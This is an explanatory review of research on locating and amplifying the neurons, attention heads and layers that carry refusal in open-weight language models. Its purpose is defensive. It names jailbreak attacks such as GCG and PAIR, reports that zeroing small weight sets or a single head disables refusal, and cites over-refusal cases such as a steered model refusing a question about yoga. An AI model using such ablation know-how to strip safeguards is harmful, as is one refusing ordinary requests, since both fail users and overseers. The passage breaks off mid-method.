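# Strengthening refusal in language models by amplifying safety neurons and safety-critical layers

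## What refusal is and which parts of a model can carry it

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and decline dangerous ones. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, typically something like "I can't help with that" followed by a reason. Chat models learn to refuse during fine-tuning, the extra training on example replies and human ratings that comes after a model has learned to predict text.

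A model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request often fails to refuse when somebody disguises the request, a technique called a jailbreak. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, measured the effect on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets). When they sent it plainly worded harmful requests, an automatic judge rated 100% of the replies safe. The share fell to 72% when they attached a string of machine-optimized characters to each request, and to 14% under a stronger attack. The weights were the same throughout, so the model still contained whatever produces the refusals. They proposed finding the few internal parts responsible and multiplying the output of those parts by a fixed number, such as 2, with no further training. Other groups hold the parts at a fixed value or retrain only those parts.

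All of this assumes that refusal depends on parts of a model small enough to single out. The evidence comes mostly from open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) with about 1 to 32 billion parameters, and may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

### A transformer as a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of a few dozen layers. The model turns each token into a vector, usually a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

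Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from the attention heads. A head assigns a weight to each token so far and brings a weighted mixture of information from those positions into the current one. The second comes from the MLP, a feed-forward block that works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of small units, the MLP neurons. In the notation of Chu and colleagues, slightly condensed, layer $\ell$ does this:

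$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \sum_h W^O_{\ell,h}\, z_{\ell,h} + \sum_j a_{\ell,j}\, w_{\ell,j}$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream, $z_{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$, and $W^O_{\ell,h}$ is the matrix that maps this output to a vector of the stream's length. In the last sum, $a_{\ell,j}$ is the activation of neuron $j$, a single number, and $w_{\ell,j}$ is its output column, a fixed vector stored in the MLP's "down-projection" matrix. The neuron adds the product $a_{\ell,j} w_{\ell,j}$ to the stream, so its output column sets the direction of its contribution and its activation sets the strength.

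In Llama, Qwen and most other recent models the MLP is gated, which means that the activation is a product of two factors:

$$a_j = \sigma(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

The vector $x$ is the residual stream after normalization, $g_j$ and $u_j$ are learned vectors (rows of the "gate" and "up" matrices), and $\sigma$ is a function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. If the dot product $g_j \cdot x$ is strongly negative, the neuron therefore adds almost nothing to the stream.

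The residual stream is a sum, so its component along any direction equals the total of what the individual heads and neurons added along that direction, plus whatever the token's starting vector held. For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 and its output column has a dot product of 0.2 with the chosen direction. The neuron then contributes 0.6. Multiplying the column by 1.5 raises that contribution to 0.9 and leaves the contributions of the other neurons in that layer unchanged. Mechanically, amplification is just this scaling, which needs no new components and adds no computation when the model runs.

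But this arithmetic is exact only where the component adds its output. Every later layer passes the altered stream through normalization and nonlinear functions, so making a contribution 1.5 times as large does not necessarily produce 1.5 times as much refusal. It may do something else entirely, and only experiments can show what an edit does.

The architecture also suggests that attention heads and neurons play different roles in refusal. Only attention moves information between positions, and Chu and colleagues conclude that heads detect harmful words in the prompt, while neurons can only transform and stabilize a signal already in the residual stream. That seems a little too strong, since a neuron at the position of the word "bomb" receives that word as input. But at the end of the prompt, where the reply begins, the signal must have arrived through attention.

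Papers count different things as a neuron, so a percentage of neurons in one paper is not comparable with a percentage in another. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts each hidden unit of the MLP as one neuron, as in the formulas above. *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the gate row and the up row separately, so each hidden unit counts twice and Qwen2.5-7B has 1,060,864 neurons. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a single entry in a weight matrix.

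### The refusal direction

To measure how much a component contributes to refusal, one needs a direction that stands for refusal. The usual recipe is a difference of averages. Collect a set $R$ of prompts that the model refuses and a set $N$ that it answers, record the residual stream at a given layer for each, and subtract:

$$d_\ell = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} r_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} r_\ell(x)$$

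*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses this form. The method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which sorted prompts by whether they were harmful, with 128 of each kind, rather than by whether the model refused them. For a well-behaved model, the two ways of sorting give nearly the same groups, but they differ on borderline prompts. Chu and colleagues also sort prompts by harmfulness, using pairs that differ by one word ("bomb" against "model"), but they average over the tokens of the reply instead of reading the stream at the end of the prompt.

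Arditi's group tested 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the refusal direction to the residual stream at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". So the direction causes refusal as well as correlating with it, although adding it clearly did not improve the model's judgment in this example.

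A model can also have the refusal direction but fail to use it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. The model complied with 1.9% of them in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. The refusal directions extracted from different languages were nearly parallel, but outside English the internal states for harmful and harmless prompts were often too close together to trigger refusal. This is about the best case for amplification, because the refusal mechanism works but receives too weak a signal.

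Refusal may involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks a capability, and finds a distinct direction for each, but steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two related findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each bring about refusal, and another group separated a direction for harmfulness from the direction for refusal. A single vector is still a useful measure, but a component that scores low against it may matter to refusal in some other way.

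### Refusing is different from not knowing

Strengthening refusal does not remove harmful knowledge from the model. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with two possible answers and told it not to reveal the right one. The model never revealed it, yet a linear classifier applied to its internal state at the same token recovered the withheld answer every time. The questions were innocuous and the model refused because it was told to, so this is indirect evidence about safety refusals, but it shows that a model can refuse to give an answer that remains intact in its internal state.

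The other approach is to suppress the harmful content itself. Zhao and colleagues distinguish safety neurons, which detect a harmful request and trigger refusal, from toxic neurons, which help produce the harmful text. They argue that suppressing toxic neurons is harder because, they say, harmful meaning spreads across the network by many routes. Each route has to be blocked, and blocking a neuron may also remove some useful ability, whereas refusal requires only one steady signal. They are arguing for their own method, which has the drawback of leaving the harmful knowledge intact for anyone who later disables the refusal. Chen and colleagues also distinguish safety from detoxification, which has the narrower aim of keeping a model from using offensive wording.

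### Measuring success, and who judges

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful reply. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, write it as an average over a set $Q$ of harmful requests:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q} D(\text{reply to } x)$$

The judge $D$ returns 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. The safety rate is the share of prompts whose replies are judged safe, so with the same prompts and the same judge it is normally 100% minus the ASR. Neither number measures how often the model refuses, because a reply that changes the subject or is gibberish will often count as safe even though it is not a refusal.

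The measured refusal rate depends on how replies are judged. Wei and colleagues count an attack as successful when the reply lacks stock refusal phrases, so gibberish counts as a success. In the study by Chu and colleagues, the human annotator counted incoherent replies as safe. Arditi and colleagues report two scores, one from matching phrases such as "I'm sorry" and one from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognize harmful text. Most recent work relies on a model of this kind.

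The choice of judge can matter more than the defense being tested. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked ten unmodified text models and found an average attack success rate of 44.5% with Qwen3Guard as the judge and 17.0% with Llama Guard 3. SN-Tune, a 2025 method that retrains selected neurons, raised the rate to 50.4% under Qwen3Guard but lowered it to 11.2% under Llama Guard 3.

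The scores are also noisy. In different experiments by Chu and colleagues, the unmodified LLaMA-3 model scores anywhere from 72% to 84% safe under the same type of attack. With 100 prompts, a five-point gap between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and it depends heavily on the requests chosen. On 1,000 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, the same group found that Llama 2 refused 69.4% before any editing and Qwen2.5 refused 18.8%. Behrouzi and colleagues use ordinary reasoning questions, which are a much easier test.

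### The test sets and attacks

An attack is adaptive if the attacker optimizes it against the hardened model, rather than reusing prompts that worked on the original model.

| Name | What it is |
|---|---|
| AdvBench | Test set of 520 plainly worded harmful requests |
| Malicious Instruction (MaliciousInstruct) | Test set of openly harmful requests on subjects such as fraud and cybercrime |
| HarmBench | Test set of harmful requests that comes with its own judge model |
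| JailbreakBench | Test set of 100 harmful instructions |
| BeaverTails | Prompt collection for probing the safety of replies |
| WildJailbreak | Plain harmful prompts together with disguised versions, such as role play |
| JailBreakV-28k | Separate large collection of jailbreak prompts |
| OR-Bench | Harmless prompts that look harmful, for measuring over-refusal |
| GCG | Attack that uses the model's gradients to optimize a string appended to the request |
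| AmpleGCG | Trained generator of GCG-like strings |
| ADV-LLM | Language model tuned over several rounds to produce jailbreaks |
| PAIR | Attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request |
| AutoDAN, AutoDAN-HGA | Genetic search for fluent, readable jailbreak prompts |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Attacker model trained by reinforcement learning to produce varied prompts |
| LLM-Fuzzer | Attack that mutates existing jailbreak prompts and keeps what works |

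The results that Zhao and colleagues report for "AutoDAN" are probably for PAIR, because the paper they cite for it introduced PAIR and their short description also fits PAIR.

### Where the idea came from

The belief that a small part of a model carries refusal dates largely from 2024. In February of that year, Wei and colleagues reported that about 3% of the weights in Llama 2 chat models were critical for safety but not for general ability. Setting those weights to zero raised the ASR on harmful requests from 0 to over 90%, while performance on ordinary tasks mostly held up. Chen and colleagues took 7-billion-parameter models without safety training and, as these generated replies, copied in the activations of 20,000 neurons from safety-trained versions of the same models. Copying these neurons, roughly 3 to 6% of the total, restored about 90% of the safety-trained versions' safety score,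 while copying 20,000 random neurons had no effect. In October, Zhou and colleagues found that disabling one attention head in Llama 2 7B chat, which holds 0.006% of the model's parameters, raised the ASR from 4% to 64%. LED, a method also from 2024, locates whole layers that are critical for safety and edits them toward safe replies.

A safeguard that depends on so little of the model is fragile, but these results also show defenders which parts to strengthen. That may not be the right response, because amplifying the same few heads leaves refusal just as concentrated. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) treats this concentration as the flaw and examines whether training could spread safety over more heads.

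## How to find the neurons and attention heads that carry refusal

To strengthen refusal at particular neurons or attention heads, a researcher needs a score for every component and a rule for how many of the highest-scoring ones to select. A component can score high because it detects harmful requests, because it pushes the reply toward refusal, or because it matters for nearly everything the model does. Amplifying the last kind disturbs ordinary answers without improving safety. Every scoring method compares two things, such as two models or two sets of prompts, and the choice of comparison determines which of these roles the method can distinguish.

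### Comparing a model before and after safety training

Chen and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on ordinary chat conversations, then gave a copy of each further training on human judgments about which of two replies is less harmful. They compared each model with its copy. Their fine-tuning method multiplies activations by learned factors and doesn't change the original weights, so a given neuron has the same input and output vectors in both versions. A difference in its activation therefore reflects how strongly each version uses it.

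The version without safety training first writes a reply to each prompt. Both versions then process the prompt together with that reply. The change score of neuron $j$ is the root-mean-square difference between its two activations over all $N$ reply tokens in the dataset:

$$S_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(a^{(1)}_{j,t}-a^{(2)}_{j,t}\right)^2}$$

The shared text matters. If each version had processed its own reply, almost every neuron would have differed simply because the words did.

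A high change score shows only that safety training altered how a neuron behaves, so Chen's group tested the top neurons by patching. Because ordinary activation patching examines a single predicted token, which is too little to judge whether a whole reply is safe, they patched the neurons at every token of the reply. For each new token, they ran the safety-trained version of the model on the text so far and recorded the chosen neurons' activations. They then ran the version without safety training on the same text with those activations copied in, and appended the token it predicted. Patching the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores restored about 90% of the safety score.

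The recovery varied with the test set. A separate model scored the replies, giving lower scores to safer text. On BeaverTails, patching lowered the chat-trained Llama 2's score from −2.4 to −12.0, slightly below the safety-trained version's −11.8. On HarmBench, it lowered the score from 5.0 to −8.0, about four-fifths of the way to the safety-trained version's −11.0. Patching random neurons from the same layers, in the same proportions, had no effect, so the result depends on which neurons within a layer are patched.

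The formula squares the differences, so a neuron that safety training turned down scores as high as one it turned up by the same amount, and amplifying a turned-down neuron could make the model less safe. The score also reflects everything else the training changed. Chen and colleagues found that many of the key neurons for helpfulness were also key neurons for safety, although the two goals required different activations from them. The neurons for reasoning were distinct, so the method can separate safety from reasoning but not cleanly from helpfulness. It also cannot distinguish detecting harm from producing a refusal. Finally, it requires a matched pair of models, so anyone who has only the finished chat model cannot use it.

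### Removing one component at a time

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, needed only the finished model. (This is the paper that introduced SN-Tune. Its authors are a different group from the Zhao, Li and colleagues who wrote *Tripwire*.) They scored each neuron by how much its removal changes the processing of a harmful query. Their neurons are single rows or columns of any weight matrix, in the attention part of a layer as well as in the MLP. For a harmful query $x$, the importance of neuron $j$ is

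$$I_j(x)=\left\lVert h_{\setminus j}(x)-h(x)\right\rVert_2$$

where $h(x)$ is the output of the neuron's layer, $h_{\setminus j}(x)$ is the same output with the neuron's weights at zero, and the double bars stand for the length of the difference vector. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its importance reaches a fixed threshold on every query in a set of harmful queries. A single query on which it matters little is enough to exclude it.

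Removing neurons one at a time to measure their importance would take far too long, but one run of the model is enough to compute the importance of every MLP neuron. Removing an MLP neuron takes away exactly the vector $a_j w_j$ that it adds, so its importance is $|a_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert$, the size of its activation times the length of its output column. For attention, the change in the attention weights approximates the importance.

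The score measures length and not direction, so a high-scoring neuron might push toward refusal, compliance or correct grammar. The procedure also doesn't compare harmful queries with harmless ones, an objection that Behrouzi and colleagues raise too. In principle, a neuron that scores high on every English sentence would pass the test.

The evidence on whether this happens in practice is mixed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran the same procedure on Wikipedia text to find what they call foundation neurons. In one variant of their training, they excluded safety neurons that were also foundation neurons. They reported that too few safety neurons remained for full protection, which suggests a large overlap. But when they set about 0.5% of the neurons in Llama 2 7B chat to zero, the average attack success rate rose from 4.2% to 87.2%, while the average score on tests of knowledge and school mathematics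 fell only from 36.5% to 34.8%. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered the average test score to 35.6%. If most of the safety neurons had been essential to general abilities, the test scores should have fallen much further.

Their safety neurons also differed by language, with typically less than 30% overlap between any two of English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. The refusal directions of different languages are nearly parallel, so these neurons seem more likely to detect harmful requests than to produce refusals. They also found that 77% of the safety neurons in Llama 2 7B chat were in attention, which fits this interpretation, but the score used to find the neurons can't distinguish between the two roles.

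Zhou and colleagues had applied the idea of removal to whole attention heads in 2024. They disabled one head at a time and measured how far the model's output probabilities for a harmful query $q$ moved:

$$\text{Ships}(q,h)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(q)\,\big\Vert\,p_{\setminus h}(q)\big)$$

Here $p(q)$ is the output distribution of the intact model, $p_{\setminus h}(q)$ is the distribution without head $h$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. In the single-head experiment, which raised the attack success rate to 64%, they chose the head separately for each query. To find heads that matter across queries, they collected the top-layer states for a set of harmful queries and measured how far the main directions of variation rotated when they removed a head. Disabling the head whose removal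 caused the largest rotation raised the attack success rate to 72%. They then added heads one by one to build groups that work together.

This score usefully measures the model's output, which on a harmful query is normally a refusal. But the divergence has no sign, so it can't distinguish a shift toward compliance from any other change. Zhou's group assumed that any departure from the usual refusal is a step toward compliance, yet a head would also score high if ablating it only garbled the text. They also found that forcing a head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens weakened safety more than shrinking its output did. Apparently, these heads contribute to safety mainly through which tokens they attend to.

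### Training a probe on each layer

A more direct way to bring in harmless prompts is to train a classifier on the activations. Behrouzi and colleagues took harmful questions from three public collections and an equal number of harmless ones from Natural Reasoning, a set of reasoning questions. They ran each prompt through the frozen model and recorded every neuron's highest activation across the prompt's tokens. They used the highest value because harmful intent may show at only a few words, and an average over all tokens would dilute it. They counted the gate and up projections separately.

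For each layer and projection they then trained a linear probe, a logistic regression that predicts from these values $\tilde a_j(x)$ whether prompt $x$ is harmful:

$$p(x)=\text{logistic}\Big(\sum_j v_j\,\tilde a_j(x)+b\Big),\qquad z_j=\frac{v_j-\mu}{s}$$

The weight $v_j$ shows how strongly the probe relies on neuron $j$ as a sign of harm. The z-score $z_j$ is the number of standard deviations $s$ that $v_j$ lies above the layer's mean weight $\mu$, which makes layers with different scales comparable. The rule keeps neurons with a positive weight and a z-score above a threshold, normally 3.

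The threshold need not be 3. After selection and training, the average attack success rate over ten models was 0.54% with a threshold of 2, 1.1% with 3 and 3.7% with 4. The strictest threshold, 4, left out neurons that could have helped in training.

A probe can discard a neuron that is equally active on all prompts, which the removal score cannot do. However, it learns any difference between the two sets of prompts, and harmful questions also differ from reasoning questions in subject and phrasing. Prompt length could matter too, since the highest activation across many tokens tends to exceed the highest across a few. The probe also uses no information about the model's replies, so at best it selects neurons that detect harm, and even a neuron that predicts harm perfectly may have no influence on whether the model refuses.

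Zhao, Li and colleagues also object that different probe weights can give the same predictions. If two neurons always have the same activation, a probe that gives them weights of 1 and 0 makes exactly the same predictions as one that gives them 0 and 1, or 0.5 each. Depending on the training run, the rule may keep one neuron, the other or neither. Layers contain many nearly redundant neurons, and the problem is worst when there are far more neurons than prompts. Consistent with this, Behrouzi's group found that retraining the probe with a different random seed changed some of the selected neurons.

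### Projecting outputs onto the refusal direction

Chu and colleagues start from the other end, with what a component adds to the residual stream while the model is refusing. They take the refusal direction $d_\ell$ of each layer $\ell$ from the replies to their 51 one-word prompt pairs. They then score an MLP neuron by the dot product of its average output with that direction:

$$c_j=\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\Big\langle \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} a_{j,t}\,w_j,\; d_\ell\Big\rangle\right]$$

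The average $\mathbb{E}_y$ is over the replies $y$ to the harmful prompts, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a reply. The score for an attention head has the same form, with the head's output in place of $a_{j,t}w_j$. The highest-scoring 1% of neurons count as safety neurons, and the highest-scoring 3% of heads count as refusal heads. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, 3% is about 31 heads.

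Projection and removal can rank the same neurons in opposite orders. Suppose the refusal direction and the output columns of two neurons all have length 1. Neuron A has an activation of 3, and its column has a dot product of 0.2 with the refusal direction. Neuron B has an activation of 1 and a dot product of 0.9. The removal score depends only on the size of a neuron's output, so A scores three times as high as B. By projection, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.9. Projection is more relevant for somebody who plans to multiply outputs by a constant, because it measures the contribution to the refusal direction that the multiplication will increase.

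The projection score measures only a component's direct contribution. An early neuron that detects harm could score zero if it writes along a different direction that later layers convert into refusal. The formula also does not normalize $d_\ell$, so ranking components from all layers together favors layers with a large difference between refusing and answering, regardless of what their components do.

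Another weakness is that the average covers only replies to harmful prompts. A neuron that adds the same amount along the refusal direction whether the prompt is harmful or harmless gets a high score, even though it contributes nothing to the difference between refusing and answering.

Chu's group measured how much the selected refusal heads add along the refusal direction at the last token of various prompts. In LLaMA-2, the heads added 0.235 on harmful prompts and 0.148 on neutral ones, so their contribution on neutral prompts was almost two-thirds as large. The separation was much better in Qwen3, at 0.976 against 0.259. In both models, the heads added even less on hard mathematics questions than on neutral prompts, so they do not simply respond to difficulty. There was no such test for the neurons.

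Projection cannot find the heads that notice harm in the first place, so Chu's group use a separate score for those, and here the one-word pairs matter most. The two prompts in a pair, such as the one with "bomb" and the one with "model", are otherwise identical, so differences in topic, style and length, which could mislead a probe, mostly disappear. For each head $h$ they compare how much attention the last token of the prompt pays to the word that changed:

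$$D_h=\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Big(A_h^{\text{harm}}(\text{last},t)-A_h^{\text{neut}}(\text{last},t)\Big)\right]$$

$T$ is the set of positions where the prompts differ, and $A_h(\text{last},t)$ is the share of the last token's attention that goes to position $t$. If a head gives "bomb" 30% of its attention and "model" 5%, the pair contributes 0.25. The top 3% of heads by this score are the detection heads.

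The pairs don't show whether a head detects a harmful request or only a harmful word, because the word that makes the request harmful, "bomb", is itself a harmful word. Prompts from OR-Bench, which look harmful but are not, help to separate the two. LLaMA-2's detection heads added 0.017 along the refusal direction on these prompts, compared with 0.020 on neutral prompts and 0.065 on harmful ones, so alarming words alone did not increase their contribution. In Qwen3, the contribution rose somewhat, from 0.049 on neutral prompts to 0.082 on OR-Bench prompts, but harmful prompts still gave 0.276. The attention score will also miss a head that detects the harmful word at an intermediate token, from which the result later passes to the last token.

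Of these methods, only the one by Chu and colleagues scores detection and refusal separately. Its weakness is that neither score uses a sample of ordinary tasks to exclude components that the model also needs for other tasks.

### Filtering neurons with statistical tests

*Tripwire* addresses that gap with a third set of prompts. Zhao, Li and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation at the last token of 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, 200 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 200 exam questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects. A neuron's mean activations on these three sets are $\mu_h$ (harmful), $\mu_b$ (benign) and $\mu_u$ (utility). A neuron must pass three filters.

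The direction filter requires $\mu_h>\mu_b$, so the neuron must be more active on harmful prompts than on benign ones. Next comes a significance filter, which applies Welch's t-test, a comparison of two means that does not assume equal spread:

$$t=\frac{\mu_h-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_h^2/n_h+s_b^2/n_b}}$$

Here $s_h$ and $s_b$ are the standard deviations, and $n_h$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of prompts. The test gives each neuron a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the true means were equal. With about a million neurons, a 5% cut-off would select tens of thousands by chance. To correct for this, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position $k$ at which $p_{(k)}\le 0.05\,k/m$, and keeps the first $k$ neurons. Under standard assumptions, at most 5% of the neurons it keeps should be false positives on average.

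The last filter removes neurons that are also active on ordinary tasks. It uses the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\mu_u-\mu_b}{\mu_h-\mu_b}$$

and drops every neuron with $\rho$ above 0.5. Consider two invented neurons, both with a harmful mean of 2.0 and a benign mean of 0.5. If the first has a utility mean of 0.6, its ratio is $0.1/1.5\approx0.07$. It treats exam questions much like any benign prompt, and the filter keeps it. If the second has a utility mean of 1.7, its ratio is $1.2/1.5=0.8$. Exam questions activate it almost as strongly as harmful requests do, and the filter drops it. The t-test sees only the harmful and benign activations, so it could not have told these two neurons apart.

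The researcher then ranks the remaining neurons by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The researcher keeps the top 1,000 or 2,500 neurons.

This ranking probably rules out more neurons than the t-test does. Zhao, Li and colleagues note that almost every neuron differs statistically between the harmful and benign prompts, so the test can exclude only a few. A false find means a neuron whose mean does not differ between HarmBench and Alpaca, so a neuron with no role in safety can still pass the test correctly. For instance, a neuron that responds to chemistry terms might pass because HarmBench includes requests about dangerous chemicals. MMLU has chemistry questions too, but a handful among 200 would barely change the utility mean.

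The ratio also rules out only neurons with high means on exam questions. A neuron with a mean of −3 on those questions, and the same harmful and benign means as before, has a ratio of about −2.3 and passes. But the model may well depend on that low value, and forcing the neuron up to 2.0 would then disturb the model.

*Tripwire* compared the filters with a probe by changing only how the neurons were selected. In each case, it held the selected neurons at fixed values on every request. GPT-5.4 judged the replies to four kinds of attack and graded answers to MT-Bench, a set of ordinary conversational questions.

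| Model | Selection | Neurons | ASR | MT-Bench score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0 | 43.0% | 4.94 | 0.0% |
| | Probe, threshold 3.0 | 3,589 | 3.3% | 4.23 | 8.8% |
| | Probe, threshold 2.5 | 7,568 | 2.9% | 3.82 | 18.8% |
| | Filters, top 1,000 | 1,001 | 6.3% | 4.70 | 2.0% |
| | Filters, top 2,500 | 2,503 | 0.8% | 4.31 | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0 | 33.1% | 6.60 | 0.0% |
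| | Probe, threshold 3.0 | 10,811 | 0.1% | 4.08 | 50.0% |
| | Probe, threshold 2.5 | 17,234 | 0.1% | 3.15 | 22.5% |
| | Filters, top 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.1% | 5.22 | 8.8% |
| | Filters, top 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.3% | 4.85 | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 0 | 24.1% | 7.40 | 0.0% |
| | Probe, threshold 3.0 | 9,664 | 2.6% | 5.50 | 12.5% |
| | Probe, threshold 2.5 | 15,808 | 0.2% | 3.88 | 62.5% |
| | Filters, top 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.3% | 7.02 | 8.0% |
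| | Filters, top 2,500 | 2,502 | 1.7% | 5.87 | 12.5% |

On Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the stricter probe selected about four times as many neurons as the larger filtered set contained. The attack success rate was similar, but the answers were worse. Zhao, Li and colleagues attribute this to the probe's failure to recognize generally important neurons. They may be right, but they did not compare sets of equal size, and holding more neurons at fixed values should do more damage however well one chooses them. The sets were closest in size on Llama 2, where the probe selected 3,589 neurons and the filters selected 2,503. The filtered set had a lower attack success rate there (0.8% against 3.3%) but caused more over-refusal, and the MT-Bench scores were almost equal. The experiment shows that the filters can find a small set that works, but it is still unclear how much better their neurons are, one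 for one.

The probe in this comparison ranks neurons by the size of their weights, so it can keep neurons that signal a harmless prompt. *NeST* discards those neurons, so the comparison does not test the *NeST* probe either.

Like the probe, the filters use only activations on prompts and ignore what the neurons write to the residual stream. *Tripwire* conjectures that its neurons both detect harm and trigger refusal. Holding the neurons at the values they take on harmful prompts makes the model refuse, and attack success falls. This supports the claim that the set as a whole triggers refusal, but it does not show which of the 2,500 neurons are responsible.

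### Different methods choose different neurons

In all of these procedures, the researcher chooses how many neurons to count as safety neurons, either directly (the top 1% or the top 2,500, for example) or indirectly through a threshold. When one group reports that 5% of neurons carry safety and another reports 0.23%, the gap partly reflects their different cutoffs and definitions of a neuron.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) gives evidence that two sensible methods can pick different neurons. The study compares ways of selecting neuron rows, including two attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients. Both trace an output back through the network to estimate how much each part contributed to it. In Llama and Qwen models, the two methods shared only a small fraction of their top rows, yet a single edit to the rows from either one made the model refuse. Editing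 random rows from the same layers did not have this effect, so the choice of rows mattered even though more than one choice worked. Which method did better depended on the model family.

The same study found that attribution was 100 to 10,000 times more accurate at identifying neurons a model can do without than selection by activation, by weight magnitude or at random. This is a reason for caution about scores based only on size, such as the removal score for MLP neurons, although the study tested activation and weight magnitude separately, not their product.

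If refusal is this redundant, a neuron's absence from a list is weak evidence that it plays no part in refusal. Keeping only the neurons that several methods agree on may not help. In the tests on general language modeling, the rows that the two attribution methods disagreed on had a stronger causal effect than those they agreed on.

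## How to find the layers that carry refusal

A model with a million neurons has only a few dozen layers, so a researcher can test every layer directly. The result is less detailed than testing individual neurons, but it shows at what depth the model starts to process harmful requests differently from harmless ones. Several later studies build on a method from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), first posted in 2024. The method aims to find a run of consecutive layers near the middle of a model, called the safety layers, so that developers can freeze them when they fine-tune a chat model for a new purpose. The first stage looks for evidence that such layers exist, and the second tries to locate where the run begins and ends. The paper tested the method on four chat models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters.

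### Where harmful and harmless prompts diverge

The first stage uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions. A chat template ends every prompt with the same token, so the residual stream at that position starts out the same for every question. Any later difference there must have arrived through attention. After each layer $\ell$, the researcher records the vector $r_\ell$ at this last token and measures the angle between the vectors of two randomly chosen questions. The quantity of interest is a difference between two average angles:

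$$\Delta_\ell=\operatorname{mean}\,\angle\big(r_\ell(n),\,r_\ell(m)\big)-\operatorname{mean}\,\angle\big(r_\ell(n),\,r_\ell(n')\big)$$

Here $n$ and $n'$ are harmless questions and $m$ is a harmful one. The harmless pairs provide a baseline, because any two questions differ in meaning.

In all four models, $\Delta_\ell$ stays near zero for the first several layers, then grows quickly, then levels off. The layers where it grows quickly are the first estimate of the safety layers. Li, Yao and colleagues also examined the pre-trained versions of three of the models, which had no safety training (the pre-trained Phi-3 is not public). According to Gahyun Baek's seminar slides on the paper, the comparison suggests that the layers take on this role during safety training.

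Two other papers support this part of the work. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, repeated the first stage on the same four models with the original harmful questions and nine new sets from a public collection. The curves had the same three phases every time, at nearly the same depths. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) took its harmful prompts from jailbreak attacks and also found that the gap opened in the middle layers.

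The meaning of the gap is less clear. Li, Su and colleagues changed the harmful questions but kept the same harmless ones throughout, so the gap may partly reflect subject and tone, a problem that also affects probes. Replacing the harmful questions with harmless ones on a single narrow subject would help test whether a similar gap appears without any harmful content. The comparison with pre-trained models helps but isn't conclusive, because a pre-trained model hasn't been trained to answer from a chat template and so may collect less information of any kind at the template's last token. Like a probe, the gap also can't show which layers cause the refusal.

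### Scaling a growing run of layers

The second stage is a causal test. It multiplies all the weights in layers $i$ to $j$ by a constant $\alpha$ and counts the refusals on 721 harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. (Li, Su and colleagues give the number of questions as 731.) It then extends the run by one layer and counts again. If $R_\alpha(i,j)$ is the number of refusals, the upper end of the safety layers is

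$$j^{*}=\arg\max_{j}\,R_\alpha(i,j)\qquad\text{for }\alpha>1,$$

and for $\alpha$ below 1 it is the $j$ that gives the fewest refusals. The lower end comes from a similar search.

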